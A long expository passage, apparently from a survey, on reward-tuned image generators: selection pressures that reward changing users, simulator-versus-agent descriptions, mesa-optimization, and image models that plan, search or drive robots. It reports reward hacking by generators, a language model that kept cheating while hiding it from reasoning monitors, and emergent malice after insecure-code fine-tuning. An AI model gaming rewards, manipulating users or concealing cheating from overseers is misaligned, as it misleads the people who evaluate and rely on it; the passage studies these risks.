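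Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts their learning rates. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although the reward and the learners' own update rule had not changed.

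One explanation is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the learner's own updates cover. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE for the outer loop, cooperation appeared again if the loop maximized total reward over several moves, but not if it maximized the reward from a single move.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every move, so a longer interval between selections can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move and is now receiving the benefit. Selection then credits that reward to the current policy. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can make the same mistake without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs from a specially arranged starting point, it learned to cooperate most of the time. From other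 starting points, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in that type, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The recommender learned to predict clicks. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and their interests faster and further.

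Among recommenders with equal accuracy, selection changed users more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it changed them less. Apparently only fairly good predictors could benefit from changing their users. Articles changed users by design in the simulation, so it shows how selection can amplify such an effect but not how large the effect is on a real service.

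DDPO and Flow-GRPO couldn't produce this kind of feedback in their original experiments, because the training prompts came from a fixed set that no image could change. But a company could create it by accident. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a generator on a frozen scorer and releases each to a separate group of users. Every month, it replaces the four versions that get the least engagement with copies of the four that get the most. This selection rewards changing users, even though each version's own training doesn't. A version whose images made its users easier to please, or drove away the fussy ones, would start the next month with an advantage.

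Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that the benefit of each learner's action goes to the next learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training, although populations of ten with selection after every move still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it had no significant effect on how much selection changed the users. They consider it unsuitable there because the copies diverge, and the best behavior in one may not be the best in another. Rotating groups of users among image generators could fail for the same reason.

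### Can a picture be dangerous without an agent behind it?

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, argues against looking for danger in incentives, as the discussion so far has done. It tells a story about a text predictor with no goals, memory or plans. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for ideas, has it write code for each idea, and runs the code.

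If the user ran the program, it might grow into a self-improving system that no one could control. In the story, this could happen without the model wanting it. Veedrac argues that a system that is very good at general tasks will find powerful solutions, and that powerful solutions are often dangerous. An agent is one way such a solution takes effect.

One reader objected in the comments that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. The reader's example was a measurement of a piece of wood to atomic precision, which is just a number on paper even if the equipment that produced it is dangerous. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because its domain is so limited, and that a book or a baseball optimized hard enough could end the world.

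A picture can hold far more information than a single number. A 512 by 512 pixel picture holds about 6.3 million bits, as much as the plain text of a long novel, and it can show a circuit diagram, a page of code or a piece of propaganda. The medium alone therefore doesn't make image generators safe, and their safety depends much more on the reward.

File size, GenEval and preference scores don't measure a picture's effect on the world, so training on them creates no systematic pressure toward pictures with large effects. Rewarding purchases, votes or time spent on a service would create that pressure. Veedrac's argument would then apply in full, because the pictures that influence people most could do harm even if they came from a simple filter.

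A picture could also contain instructions that someone carries out, such as a design for a weapon. Reward training would find a working design only if the scorer could recognize one and the generator sometimes produced one. The rarity of working designs offers much less protection if the generator can already draw them.

Another reader disagreed that agency and optimization power are separate, because carrying out a plan requires thinking along the way as well as at the start. Veedrac answered that proposing good next actions is still different from being the agent that takes them. On either view, a finished drawing can't correct itself when a step fails. Someone has to notice the failure and ask for a new drawing. If a program does this automatically, the generator becomes part of a much longer episode.

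## Is a reward-tuned generator better described as a simulator or as an agent?

The text predictor in Veedrac's story had no goal of its own, yet it wrote a program that pursued one. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), cites Veedrac's essay and calls a model trained to predict a body of data a *simulator*. The model supplies a rule for how things unfold, and whatever unfolds under that rule, such as a character in a story, is a *simulacrum*. The laws of physics govern a student taking an exam, but if she fails because she didn't study, we don't attribute the failure to physics. Similarly, a language model can write a scene between a thief and a detective without sharing the aims of either.

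The essay is about language models, but its definition also covers image models. If someone asks for "a burglar studying a floor plan", the picture shows a person planning a burglary, but the generator itself isn't planning one. It will also draw a police officer arresting the burglar if the next prompt asks for that.

The gap between the model and the agents it depicts is wider for pictures than for text. A language model can continue the burglar's scheme for pages, because each line he speaks affects the next. Denoising makes a single moment clearer without moving the scene forward in time. In a table of borderline cases, janus accordingly doesn't count diffusion models as stepping a process forward, and puts a question mark next to whether their training leads them to match the data faithfully.

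Not everyone accepts the idea, even for language models. In the comments on the essay, Oliver Habryka calls its core thesis wrong and borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The web may contain a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply primes, but a model would have to factor the numbers to predict the list perfectly. Similarly, an image network might have to solve a maze to restore the solution line in a noisy photograph of it. Training by prediction therefore doesn't rule out a search inside the network.

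Rohin Shah, first author of the work on goal misgeneralization, defends the essay as an approximate account of behavior. He suggests predicting what a base model will write by asking what real process would have produced the text so far. He agrees that the essay does not support claims about mechanism. So "simulator" describes an untuned image generator's outputs well, but does not establish how the generator works internally.

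### What reward training might do to a simulator

janus gives a reason not to expect a pure predictor to care about the consequences of its output, which is that training never samples the output and evaluates what follows from it. Reward training does exactly that.

An appendix to the essay discusses a similar case, the *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. One such generator of anime characters always posed them with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, and the second network could judge the generator only on the pictures it produced, so hiding the hands made those pictures harder to detect. The simpler scenes that Hong and colleagues got from training on an object detector may have a similar cause. janus would be willing to call a text generator an agent if this kind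 of training taught it to steer conversations away from subjects that might expose it.

There are three main accounts of what happens when a simulator is trained on a reward. One is that it keeps simulating, but simulates a narrower range of things. On this account, a chatbot is a text predictor that now nearly always plays the same character, a helpful assistant. A generator tuned on the aesthetic predictor would also still imitate pictures, but nearly always those of a certain kind of illustrator.

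A second account treats the reward as evidence, as in the Bayesian reading of the tilted formula. The tuned model then predicts what pictures look like given that they scored well. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors discuss this possibility for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Unlike simple narrowing, this account implies how often each kind of picture should appear. It also explains the captions above the turtles, since the pictures that scored well with LLaVA include some that did so for a bad reason.

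On the third account, training gradually replaces prediction with the pursuit of a goal. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) describes two ways for a simulator to give rise to an agent. The simulator can depict one, or reinforcement learning can turn the model itself into one. The paper says the second happens when developers fine-tune a language model on human feedback, but it offers no test for distinguishing a new agent from a simulator that keeps depicting the same agent.

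Experiments on language models from 2025 give some support to both sides. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it also began to praise Hitler and encourage self-harm. A simulator account explains this fairly easily, because someone who secretly writes insecure code is likely to be malicious in other ways. In another, researchers penalized a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating on a task. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, which looks more like an agent pursuing reward.

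A defender of the simulator view can explain any goal-directed behavior by saying that the model is simulating someone with that goal, which makes the simulator and agent descriptions hard to compare. The two are also not true opposites, and a model might start out as a simulator and become more like a single agent as reward training continues. To test one description against the other, we need predictions on which they differ.

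### What each description predicts

Suppose a user requests a gloomy portrait. The base model draws one 90% of the time and a cheerful one otherwise, and the scorer rates cheerful portraits one point higher even for this prompt. At $\beta=0.25$, the tilted formula multiplies the odds of a cheerful portrait by 55, so 86% of the portraits come out cheerful. An ideally conditioned simulator therefore departs from the prompt most of the time, much as an agent seeking a high score would, so these departures alone can't distinguish the two.

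The descriptions differ more in situations that training didn't cover:

| Situation | Simulator with shifted output | Agent pursuing a learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt for a low-scoring picture | Often disobeys if the tilt is strong | Disobeys |
| Unfamiliar kind of prompt | Keeps the look that training favored | Keeps or drops the look, depending on what would serve the goal |
| Unusual starting noise | Moves toward ordinary pictures from its shifted range, or fails | Moves toward the goal, even by unusual means |
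| A half-finished picture from elsewhere | Continues in the style it finds, with some drift | Redirects the picture toward the goal |
| Further training on a new reward | Habits change piece by piece | Many habits could change together, if the update redirects the goal |

The fourth row adapts a remark about AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, by Charlie Steiner, another commenter on janus's essay. Given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero won't continue in his style, because its training rewarded strong moves rather than faithful imitation. The equivalent for an image generator would be to start from a child's drawing with some noise added, which a good simulator should finish as a child's drawing.

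### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether generators follow prompts for images that many reward models score low. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had a language model add requests for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as clashing colors, poor lighting or negative emotions. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. If a generator follows the altered prompt, its second picture should score much lower on HPSv3 than its first when both are scored against the original caption.

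| Generator | HPSv3 score of the "ugly" picture | Change from the ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.54 | −5.18 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 6.55 | −4.93 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 10.68 | −2.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 9.07 | −3.17 |
| The same, tuned with DanceGRPO | 12.78 | −1.11 |

The DanceGRPO model, which was trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, often failed to follow the request. In about 64% of cases, its second picture matched the altered prompt no better than its first. Tuning on PickScore also made the "ugly" pictures prettier, but the tuned model's second picture matched the altered prompt better than its first about as often as the base model's did. Tuning on GenEval, which doesn't measure beauty, changed little.

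Reward models differ in how much they penalize images for following the prompt. Guo and colleagues showed each scorer both pictures along with the altered prompt, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that matched the prompt better. PickScore did so 85% of the time, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 only 38%. CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, did so 91% of the time, so most of the errors probably come from the preference training rather than the difficulty of the prompts.

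Differences in training reward could explain why one tuned generator follows prompts more often than another, without either being an agent. PickScore usually gives the higher score to the picture that follows the prompt, and the model trained on it usually follows the prompt. HPSv2.1 shows little preference either way, and the model trained partly on it often doesn't follow the prompt. If following the prompt raised the reward more in one training run than in another, the first run would reinforce it more. The two models also have different base models, and Guo and colleagues think that FLUX.1-dev had probably already been tuned for looks.

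A comparison within one model would be more informative. Experimenters could sort the altered prompts by whether HPSv2.1 scores the picture that follows the prompt higher, then check whether the DanceGRPO model follows the prompts in that group more often. If the model only has a fixed tendency to make polished pictures, the two groups should differ little. Guo and colleagues' averages over all prompts can't show whether the groups differ.

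Their test on faces has the same limitation. They asked for the same scenes with different emotions and measured how clearly the face showed each emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DanceGRPO model scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev. Either a habit of drawing pleasant faces or a search for high scores would produce this pattern.

Developers can also change the reward. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for following the prompt that caps a picture's score if it fails the most important criteria, however good it is otherwise. A generator trained on such a reward should follow prompts more closely, whether it is better described as a simulator or as an agent.

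### New frequencies or a new rule?

If reward training only changes how often a simulator produces each picture, the tuned model's successes should already appear among the base model's samples. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, checked this for the GenEval version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues released. They had both models generate 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts not used in training, starting from the same noises. They applied a stricter rule than GenEval does, requiring exactly the requested number of objects.

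| Skill | Base model, one picture | Base model, at least one success in 32 | Tuned model, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Color | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Two objects, each with its own color | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

For the first four skills, one picture from the tuned model is as good as the best of 4 to 10 pictures from the base model. Zhang and Liu call this *sharpening*. Someone with the base model and the GenEval judge could get much of the same benefit by generating several pictures and keeping the one the judge scores highest.

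The results for position are different. On 31 prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the base model failed all 32 attempts at each, while the tuned model succeeds 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu call this *unlocking*, but the base model could already succeed occasionally. Zero successes in 32 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, and when they drew 128 pictures from the base model for each of these prompts, about 1.4% had both objects in the right arrangement.

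A strong enough tilt could in principle turn 1.4% into 93%, so the size of the gain doesn't refute the conditioning account. Its pattern across prompts is harder to explain. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the tilted formula multiplies the odds of success by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}$, for every prompt. Zhang and Liu grouped the prompts by how often the base model solved them, which allows a rough check using the midpoint of each group:

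| Base successes in 32 | Other skills: success after training | Odds multiplied by | Position: success after training | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.44 | 16 | 0.91 | 210 |
| 3–8 | 0.82 | 22 | 0.97 | 160 |
| 9–16 | 0.93 | 21 | 0.95 | 30 |

A single multiplier of about 20 fits the other skills well. For position, the multiplier falls from about 210 to 30, and for the 31 prompts with no successes it is over 900. These figures are approximate because the real reward gives partial credit and a few detector errors can change the multiplier a lot when success is close to 100%. Still, position prompts end up at nearly the same success rate regardless of where they started, which reweighting each prompt's pictures by a common factor would not produce.

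Zhang and Liu argue that the base model gives little attention to words like "left of", and that this one fault causes failures on many prompts. Rewarding successes on some of these prompts then corrects the fault for the rest, much as Black and colleagues concluded about the dolphin on a bike. So training changed the rule itself. The change may have made the model a better simulator, since real pictures captioned "a cup left of an umbrella" presumably show the cup on the left.

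Another of their examples shows that a good simulation can score poorly. For "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy, which is a sensible guess at what an image with that caption would show. The detector classifies the toy as a "teddy bear", so the picture fails. The model tuned with a KL penalty keeps drawing toys, while a version tuned without the penalty draws the kind of bear that the detector accepts, always in the same pale style. Of four color prompts that the base model never solved, the penalized model solved one at least once and the unpenalized model solved all four.

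Removing the penalty therefore moved the generator away from the likely meaning of the caption and toward the judge's interpretation. That fits the idea that reward can displace prediction but, as with the turtle captions, selection alone could have produced the change.

### Unusual noise and further training

Zhang and Liu used only ordinary random noise, so their results don't show what the tuned model does with noise unlike any in training. An experimenter could test this by starting from noise with a faint picture hidden in it, or with an unusual average brightness. Recovering from such a start would on its own be weak evidence of a goal, because every denoiser learns to turn noisy inputs into likely pictures. It would be stronger evidence if the tuned model reached a high score by a means that neither it nor the base model normally uses.

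Their training runs provide better evidence on how new behavior spreads. They kept 20 object classes out of training and tested the model as it learned. After as many as 26,000 training pictures, the gain was about equal to one extra try with the base model, and prompts it had never solved mostly stayed unsolved. Later training on between 44,000 and 78,000 pictures of spatial relations enabled the model to solve some of these prompts, first for objects that had appeared in training and then, more slowly, for the others.

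If training had given the model a general goal of satisfying the relation in the prompt, its performance on the new objects should have improved at about the same time as on the training objects. The delay fits a set of corrections that generalize gradually. But this was a new skill, and a model might still change all at once if later training redirected a goal it already had.

Describing a frozen text-to-image generator as a simulator or as an agent gives no reason to expect it to resist retraining. Its inputs are the same during training and use, so it cannot behave well only during training.

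### Looking for a search inside the network

The strongest version of the agent view comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), also by Hubinger and colleagues. They argue that training can lead to mesa-optimization, in which the network searches for options that do well on an objective represented inside it. That objective needn't be the one the trainers used.

In a denoiser, the search could take place within one pass through the network or extend over many steps, with intermediate results stored in the noisy image. Evidence of a search would include signs that the network represents several possible layouts, estimates how good each one is and chooses accordingly. Training is most likely to produce a search when good outputs are too varied for the network to learn as fixed habits. Arranging many objects correctly might therefore require one, while brightening colors or simplifying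 backgrounds does not.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied the internal activity of Stable Diffusion v1.4, the base model for DDPO. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite this activity as a short list of active concepts from a large dictionary. They labeled a concept with an object if the concept was active where that object appeared in the picture, then tried to predict from the active concepts where each object would end up.

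The network's activity during the first step predicted the rough layout of the finished picture, even though the network's estimate of that picture still showed nothing recognizable. The overlap between predicted and actual object areas was about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy leveled off by the middle of the generation process.

The effect of changing the concepts depended on the generation step. In the early steps, Tinaz and colleagues could move a bee, a book or a dog into a chosen quarter of the picture. By the middle steps this no longer worked, but they could make the whole picture look like a cartoon without moving anything. Near the end, only fine texture changed. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) cites earlier work that found the same order, with layout first, then content, then material and style.

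These results make a long search over layouts less likely, because the network sets a rough arrangement almost immediately and can't easily change it after the midpoint. They are still consistent with a quick search within the first few passes. When the researchers moved an object early, the later steps left it in its new place, so the network wasn't steering back to a particular layout. But a prompt like "An apple in a basket" doesn't specify a position, so matching it didn't require moving the object back. The experiments also used a base model, so they can't show what reward training adds.

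The same intervention on the GenEval model would be a better test. For the prompt "a cup left of an umbrella", an experimenter could hold the cup on the right during the early steps. If the network then moved the umbrella even further right, it would have reached the requested arrangement by an unusual route. That would be evidence of a search, though a very general rule for "left of" might produce the same result.

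### Where the two descriptions disagree

Much of the dispute is about words. Both sides can accept that the generator isn't the burglar it draws, that training shifted its output, that it has learned real skills, and even that it contains a search. janus allows in a footnote that training for accurate prediction might favor goal-like machinery inside a model, whose goal would be a good prediction. A network would still be a simulator if it searched for an arrangement of four cups because pictures with the given caption show four cups.

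The simulator and agent descriptions give different accounts of what guides generation when a faithful picture and a high-scoring one differ. Researchers could test this with the cartoon concept, because Black and colleagues' run with LLaVA started from the same base model and drifted toward cartoons. They would need to check that the dictionary still fits the tuned network, then compare the concept's activity before and after tuning. If the network aims for a high score from LLaVA, the concept should become more active only where a cartoon would raise that score.

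Researchers could then suppress the concept during the middle steps, when it controls style. A shifted simulator should produce a more ordinary picture, while a network steering toward a good description might compensate, for instance by making the animal larger or writing its name beside it.

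## What changes when an image model plans in text, uses tools or controls a robot?

Most reward-tuned generators turn one prompt into one picture and get no response to it. Some newer systems write a plan before they draw, inspect and revise their pictures, search the web, or steer a robot arm. In several of these, the outside world's response to the model's actions becomes part of the model's next input.

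### Writing a plan before drawing

In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an image model that plans in words. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, which can produce both text and image tokens. Given a prompt, the model writes a short passage describing the picture. The program then feeds it the prompt, the passage and a marker that starts an image, and the model generates the image tokens.

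For each training prompt, the model writes eight passages and generates a picture from each. The reward is the average of three scores: HPS, an object detector's score, and a question-answering model's confidence that each object appears as described. GRPO then gives the same advantage to every token in a passage and its picture. Suppose that for "A pig on the bottom of a train" one passage adds that the pig is lying down, and its picture scores above the group's average. The update then makes the whole passage more probable, including words that had no effect on the picture. The scorers don't take the passage as input, so it can affect the reward only through the picture.

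Training used 6,786 prompts and no example pictures. On WISE, which requires world knowledge, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.54, compared with 0.50 for FLUX.1-dev. On T2I-CompBench, which tests colors, shapes and arrangements, the average rose by about 13 points. The WISE result is better evidence that the improvement extends beyond the training prompts, because many of those prompts came from T2I-CompBench's training set. However, Jiang and colleagues slightly changed the planning instruction for WISE.

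They also trained the passage and the image tokens separately:

| What training changed | Color (T2I-CompBench) | Culture (WISE) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model, no passage) | 0.64 | 0.30 | 6.98 |
| Image tokens, no passage | 0.78 | 0.35 | 6.26 |
| Passage only | 0.81 | 0.49 | 8.18 |
| Passage and image tokens | 0.81 | 0.56 | 8.20 |

The variety score is roughly the number of clearly different pictures among ten for the same prompt. Training without a passage reduced variety, as reward training often does. The models with passages produced more varied pictures than the base model, but some of that increase may come from the passage differing each time, since the base model generated its pictures without one.

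Asking the untrained model to write a passage first hardly helped. Its passages sometimes left out an object from the prompt, and it often drew the wrong picture even when the passage was complete.

Planning in text doesn't prevent reward hacking. Hong and colleagues used T2I-R1's training setup on the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and added their penalty for malformed objects. The realism rating on WISE rose from 0.49 to 0.56, so the original combination of rewards had left many of these faults uncorrected.

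### Does the text guide the picture?

A model might score higher with a passage than without one because the passage contains a useful plan, because it states a fact that the prompt only hints at, or because extra words help whatever they say. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, separated these causes by replacing the passage with other texts while keeping the generator, sampling settings and random seeds fixed. They tested T2I-R1; BAGEL, which can also write before it draws; and a pair of models in which the language model Qwen3-8B writes prompts for the diffusion model SDXL.

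The table shows how much each text changed the WISE score, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with no text at all.

| Text supplied | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Qwen3-8B with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of the same length as the system's own passage | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own passage | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| One sentence by Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |
| The benchmark's description of the right answer | +0.64 | +0.76 | +0.41 |

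Filler made of general photography advice didn't help, so length alone can't explain the gains. One sentence naming the subject and a few details helped about as much as the system's own passage of more than 100 words. For T2I-R1, the sentence scored higher in the table, but a second automatic judge rated the two equal.

BAGEL's own passage added 0.61 on prompts that it failed without one, and nothing on prompts it already got right. Writing down its own short guess at the subject added 0.33 when the guess was correct and 0.05 when it was wrong.

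Xu and colleagues tested which details reach the picture by writing 20 scenes in which only the passage specified an object's color, a number of objects, a left-right arrangement and an object that should be absent. Stating the color raised the share of correct pictures by 45 to 58 percentage points. Changing the number from two to five had little effect on any of the generators. They did only slightly better when the same sentence was in the user's prompt, so most of that failure is due to their weakness at counting.

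T2I-R1 was also unusually sensitive to wording. A paraphrase lowered its color accuracy by 37 points, compared with 10 for BAGEL. Reward training may have tuned the image tokens to the phrases the model tends to write, but comparing two models with different designs is only weak evidence for this.

In one case, most of the plan never reached the generator. SDXL's text encoder reads only 77 tokens, and 93% of Qwen3-8B's plans were longer. When Xu and colleagues cut the plans off at that limit, 272 of 286 images stayed byte-for-byte identical.

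Even text that does reach the generator can interfere with drawing. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts whose answer takes several steps to work out, such as how many apples remain after some have been added and removed. T2I-R1 drew the right picture 4.8% of the time without reasoning and 5.2% with it. When the generator received only the final description, without the original prompt or the intermediate reasoning, accuracy rose to 24.2%. For BAGEL the three figures were 6.6%, 17.8% and 62.6%. The models had often worked out what to draw, but the rest of the text interfered.

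*From "What" to "How"* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning from its own model made the pictures less accurate. Like the other results, this shows that useful text helps, but not that the model needs long reasoning. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Efficiency for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) finds redundant descriptions in T2I-R1's passages. According to Xu and colleagues, that work removed 54% of a generator's reasoning tokens with no loss of quality.

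The text guides the picture mainly by specifying what to draw, as a better prompt would. Working out what to draw can still take reasoning, but these experiments measure only how much the finished text helps. Writing the text also gives the model no new information from the outside world, since it reads only the user's prompt and its own words.

### Searching, inspecting and trying again

*ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an image model access to outside information. The model is Emu3.5, which handles text and pictures as tokens in a single sequence. At each turn, it writes reasoning and then searches for text, searches for images, or draws. Search results and finished drawings stay in the sequence, so the model can inspect a drawing, look something up and draw again. The model also determines when to stop.

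When asked to draw "Thomas Edison's greatest invention", the model first ran a text search. According to the results, the light bulb is Edison's most famous invention, but he preferred the phonograph. The model then searched for pictures of Edison and both inventions, and drew him standing between them.

Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 7,132 recorded sequences in which another system searched and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image drew the pictures. They then applied GRPO to whole sequences. The main reward weights the final caption and the final picture equally, while smaller terms favor correct formatting and penalize sequences that are long or never produce a picture. Every token the model produced in a sequence gets the same advantage, from the first search query to the last image token. The update excludes the returned search results because the model didn't write them.

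ToolArtist scored 0.79 on WISE, compared with 0.49 for Emu3.5 and 0.77 for two earlier search-based systems. On a benchmark of scenes from 244 countries and regions, it scored 22.1, far above Emu3.5 (13.2) but barely above Qwen-Image (21.8), an ordinary image generator. Some of the improvement over Emu3.5 may come from imitating a much stronger generator's pictures. The main results omit the model trained only by imitation, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

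Other systems leave the drawing to a separate generator. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), a navigator model sends a prompt to an image generator, and a reviewer returns a critique and a numerical score. The navigator then chooses whether to stop, refine the picture or start again. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) trains an agent to collect facts and reference pictures for an image generator. *InterleaveThinker* (2026) uses several agents to direct existing generators through a sequence of text and pictures.

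| System | What chooses the next action | What reinforcement learning trains |
|---|---|---|
| ToolArtist | The model that also draws | Reasoning, searches, captions and image tokens |
| Generation Navigator | The navigator | The navigator's choices over all turns |
| Gen-Searcher | The search agent, until it hands over to the generator | The search agent |
| InterleaveThinker | The directing agents | The directing agents, with the generators frozen |

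The navigator receives critiques and scores while it works, so it could respond to a new reviewer without further training. Even if it ignored the reviews, the new reviewer's scores would affect the output, because the program returns the session's highest-scored picture.

Seeing the reviews also lets the navigator stop once a picture is good enough. Suppose each new picture succeeds 40% of the time, a success adds 1 point, and every picture after the first subtracts 0.1. A system that makes a fixed number of pictures does best with three, averaging 0.58 points. A system that can make up to four but stops at the first success averages 0.75. *Generation Navigator*'s reward encourages this kind of stopping because it combines the quality of the best picture with terms for using few turns and for not making a good picture worse.

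When a model plans or uses tools, time and attempts become resources, which they aren't during denoising. In *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), a planner has a limited budget of generation and editing calls and can return to any earlier picture. In one example, it returns to its first attempt, though a later picture was better, and the edited version passes every check. Keeping a mediocre picture can therefore help later.

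A system can also work in a loop without planning much. *GenAgent* (2026) describes a model that calls a generator and rewrites the prompt until it judges the image good enough or reaches the round limit. In *RS-Gen* (2026), an agent picks generation and editing tools, and the loop ends when a visual checking tool accepts the picture.

Commercial products have similar features. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the "thinking mode" can reason, use tools and search the web before it produces a picture. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* documentation lists search and multi-turn editing as features of Nano Banana 2.1. In conversational editing, the user often chooses the next action by asking for a change. We can't tell from these features whether the companies used reinforcement learning on whole sessions, single pictures or neither.

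### Denoising a plan of action

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, applied diffusion to control a year before DDPO. Their model, Diffuser, doesn't draw pictures. It denoises a *trajectory*, a table of the states a robot will pass through and the actions it will take:

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \cdots & s_T \\ a_0 & a_1 & \cdots & a_T \end{bmatrix}$$

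The model learns from recorded trajectories the way an image generator learns from pictures. To generate a trajectory, it starts from a table of random numbers, with one column per time step, and refines all the columns together, so a later state can influence an earlier action. The result describes a course of events, unlike a picture.

Janner and colleagues show that two standard tricks from image generation then become ways of planning. Inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a picture, can fill in the route between a fixed start and a fixed goal. Guidance uses a second network that predicts a trajectory's total reward $R(\tau)$ and nudges each denoising step toward higher values. The aim is to sample from

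$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}$$

This is the tilted formula with $\beta = 1$, applied to plans while the system runs. The trained diffusion network represents what trajectories usually look like, and the guidance supplies the goal. Replacing the reward predictor changes the next plan without changing the diffusion network's weights. After the robot carries out the first action, the program reads the robot's new state and denoises a new plan from there.

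### Drawing a robot's next movement

In *Generative Image as Action Models*, Shridhar, Lo and James (2024) introduced GENIMA, which uses an actual image generator. They fine-tuned SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, to draw colored balls on camera pictures of a robot arm. The balls mark where the base, elbow, wrist and gripper should be 20 time steps later. Stripes on each ball show how far the joint should turn, and the color of the gripper's ball shows whether it should be open or closed.

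A separate network, the controller, converts the balls into 20 sets of joint positions. Shridhar and colleagues trained it on balls in front of random backgrounds, so that it would follow the balls and ignore the rest of the scene. The robot carries out the movements, four cameras take new pictures, and the generator draws the next balls.

Both networks learned without reward, by imitating 50 demonstrations of each of 25 simulated tasks. In testing, the model attempted each task 150 times, 50 with each of three saved versions.

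| System | Average success | Open a window | Move a hanger | Slide a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIMA | 49.6% | 69.3% | 94.0% | 12.7% |
| ACT (the controller's design, used alone) | 39.6% | 8.0% | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| SuSIE (draws the desired scene instead) | 21.8% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 73.8% | 96.7% | 76.0% | 99.3% |

GENIMA beat ACT on 16 of the 25 tasks. 3D Diffuser Actor did better than GENIMA on most of the 25, with the help of depth cameras and motion-planning software that GENIMA doesn't use. Diffusion Policy's score is weak evidence of how well that method works in general, because the method reached 75% on one of the tasks when trained on that task alone. Shridhar and colleagues also tried GENIMA on nine tasks with a real robot.

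GENIMA performed well with new object colors, lighting and table textures, partly because its generator redrew the scene in the colors used during training. GENIMA failed to adapt to new camera positions.

More recent work connects the two networks more closely. In *ImageWAM* (2026), an image-editing model and an action network share information through a common attention mechanism, so the action network doesn't have to get its instructions from a finished image.

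### The same network with different connections

A generator's place in a larger system can matter more than the kind of calculation it performs. GENIMA's generator removes noise from pictures just as DDPO's does, but GENIMA's drawings are used to control a robot arm, whose movements change the next camera pictures.

| System | Do outputs change later inputs? | Does reward depend on those later states? | Does it adjust to what it observes? |
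|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-R1 | Only through its own text and image tokens | Only through the finished picture | No, it observes nothing outside |
| ToolArtist | Yes, through search results and earlier drawings | Yes, through the final caption and picture | Yes, within one request |
| Generation Navigator | Yes, through new pictures and reviews | Yes, over the whole session | Yes |
| Diffuser | Yes, by moving the robot | Yes, guidance uses the predicted reward of the whole plan | Yes, by planning again |
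| GENIMA | Yes, by moving the robot | It has no reward | Yes, by drawing new targets |

When Zhao and colleagues removed the summaries attached to ToolArtist's image search results, its WISE score fell from 0.79 to 0.61, which is direct evidence that the system uses its observations. The reward also gives ToolArtist an instrumental incentive to find information, because a good search can improve the final picture, but this incentive lasts only until the request ends.

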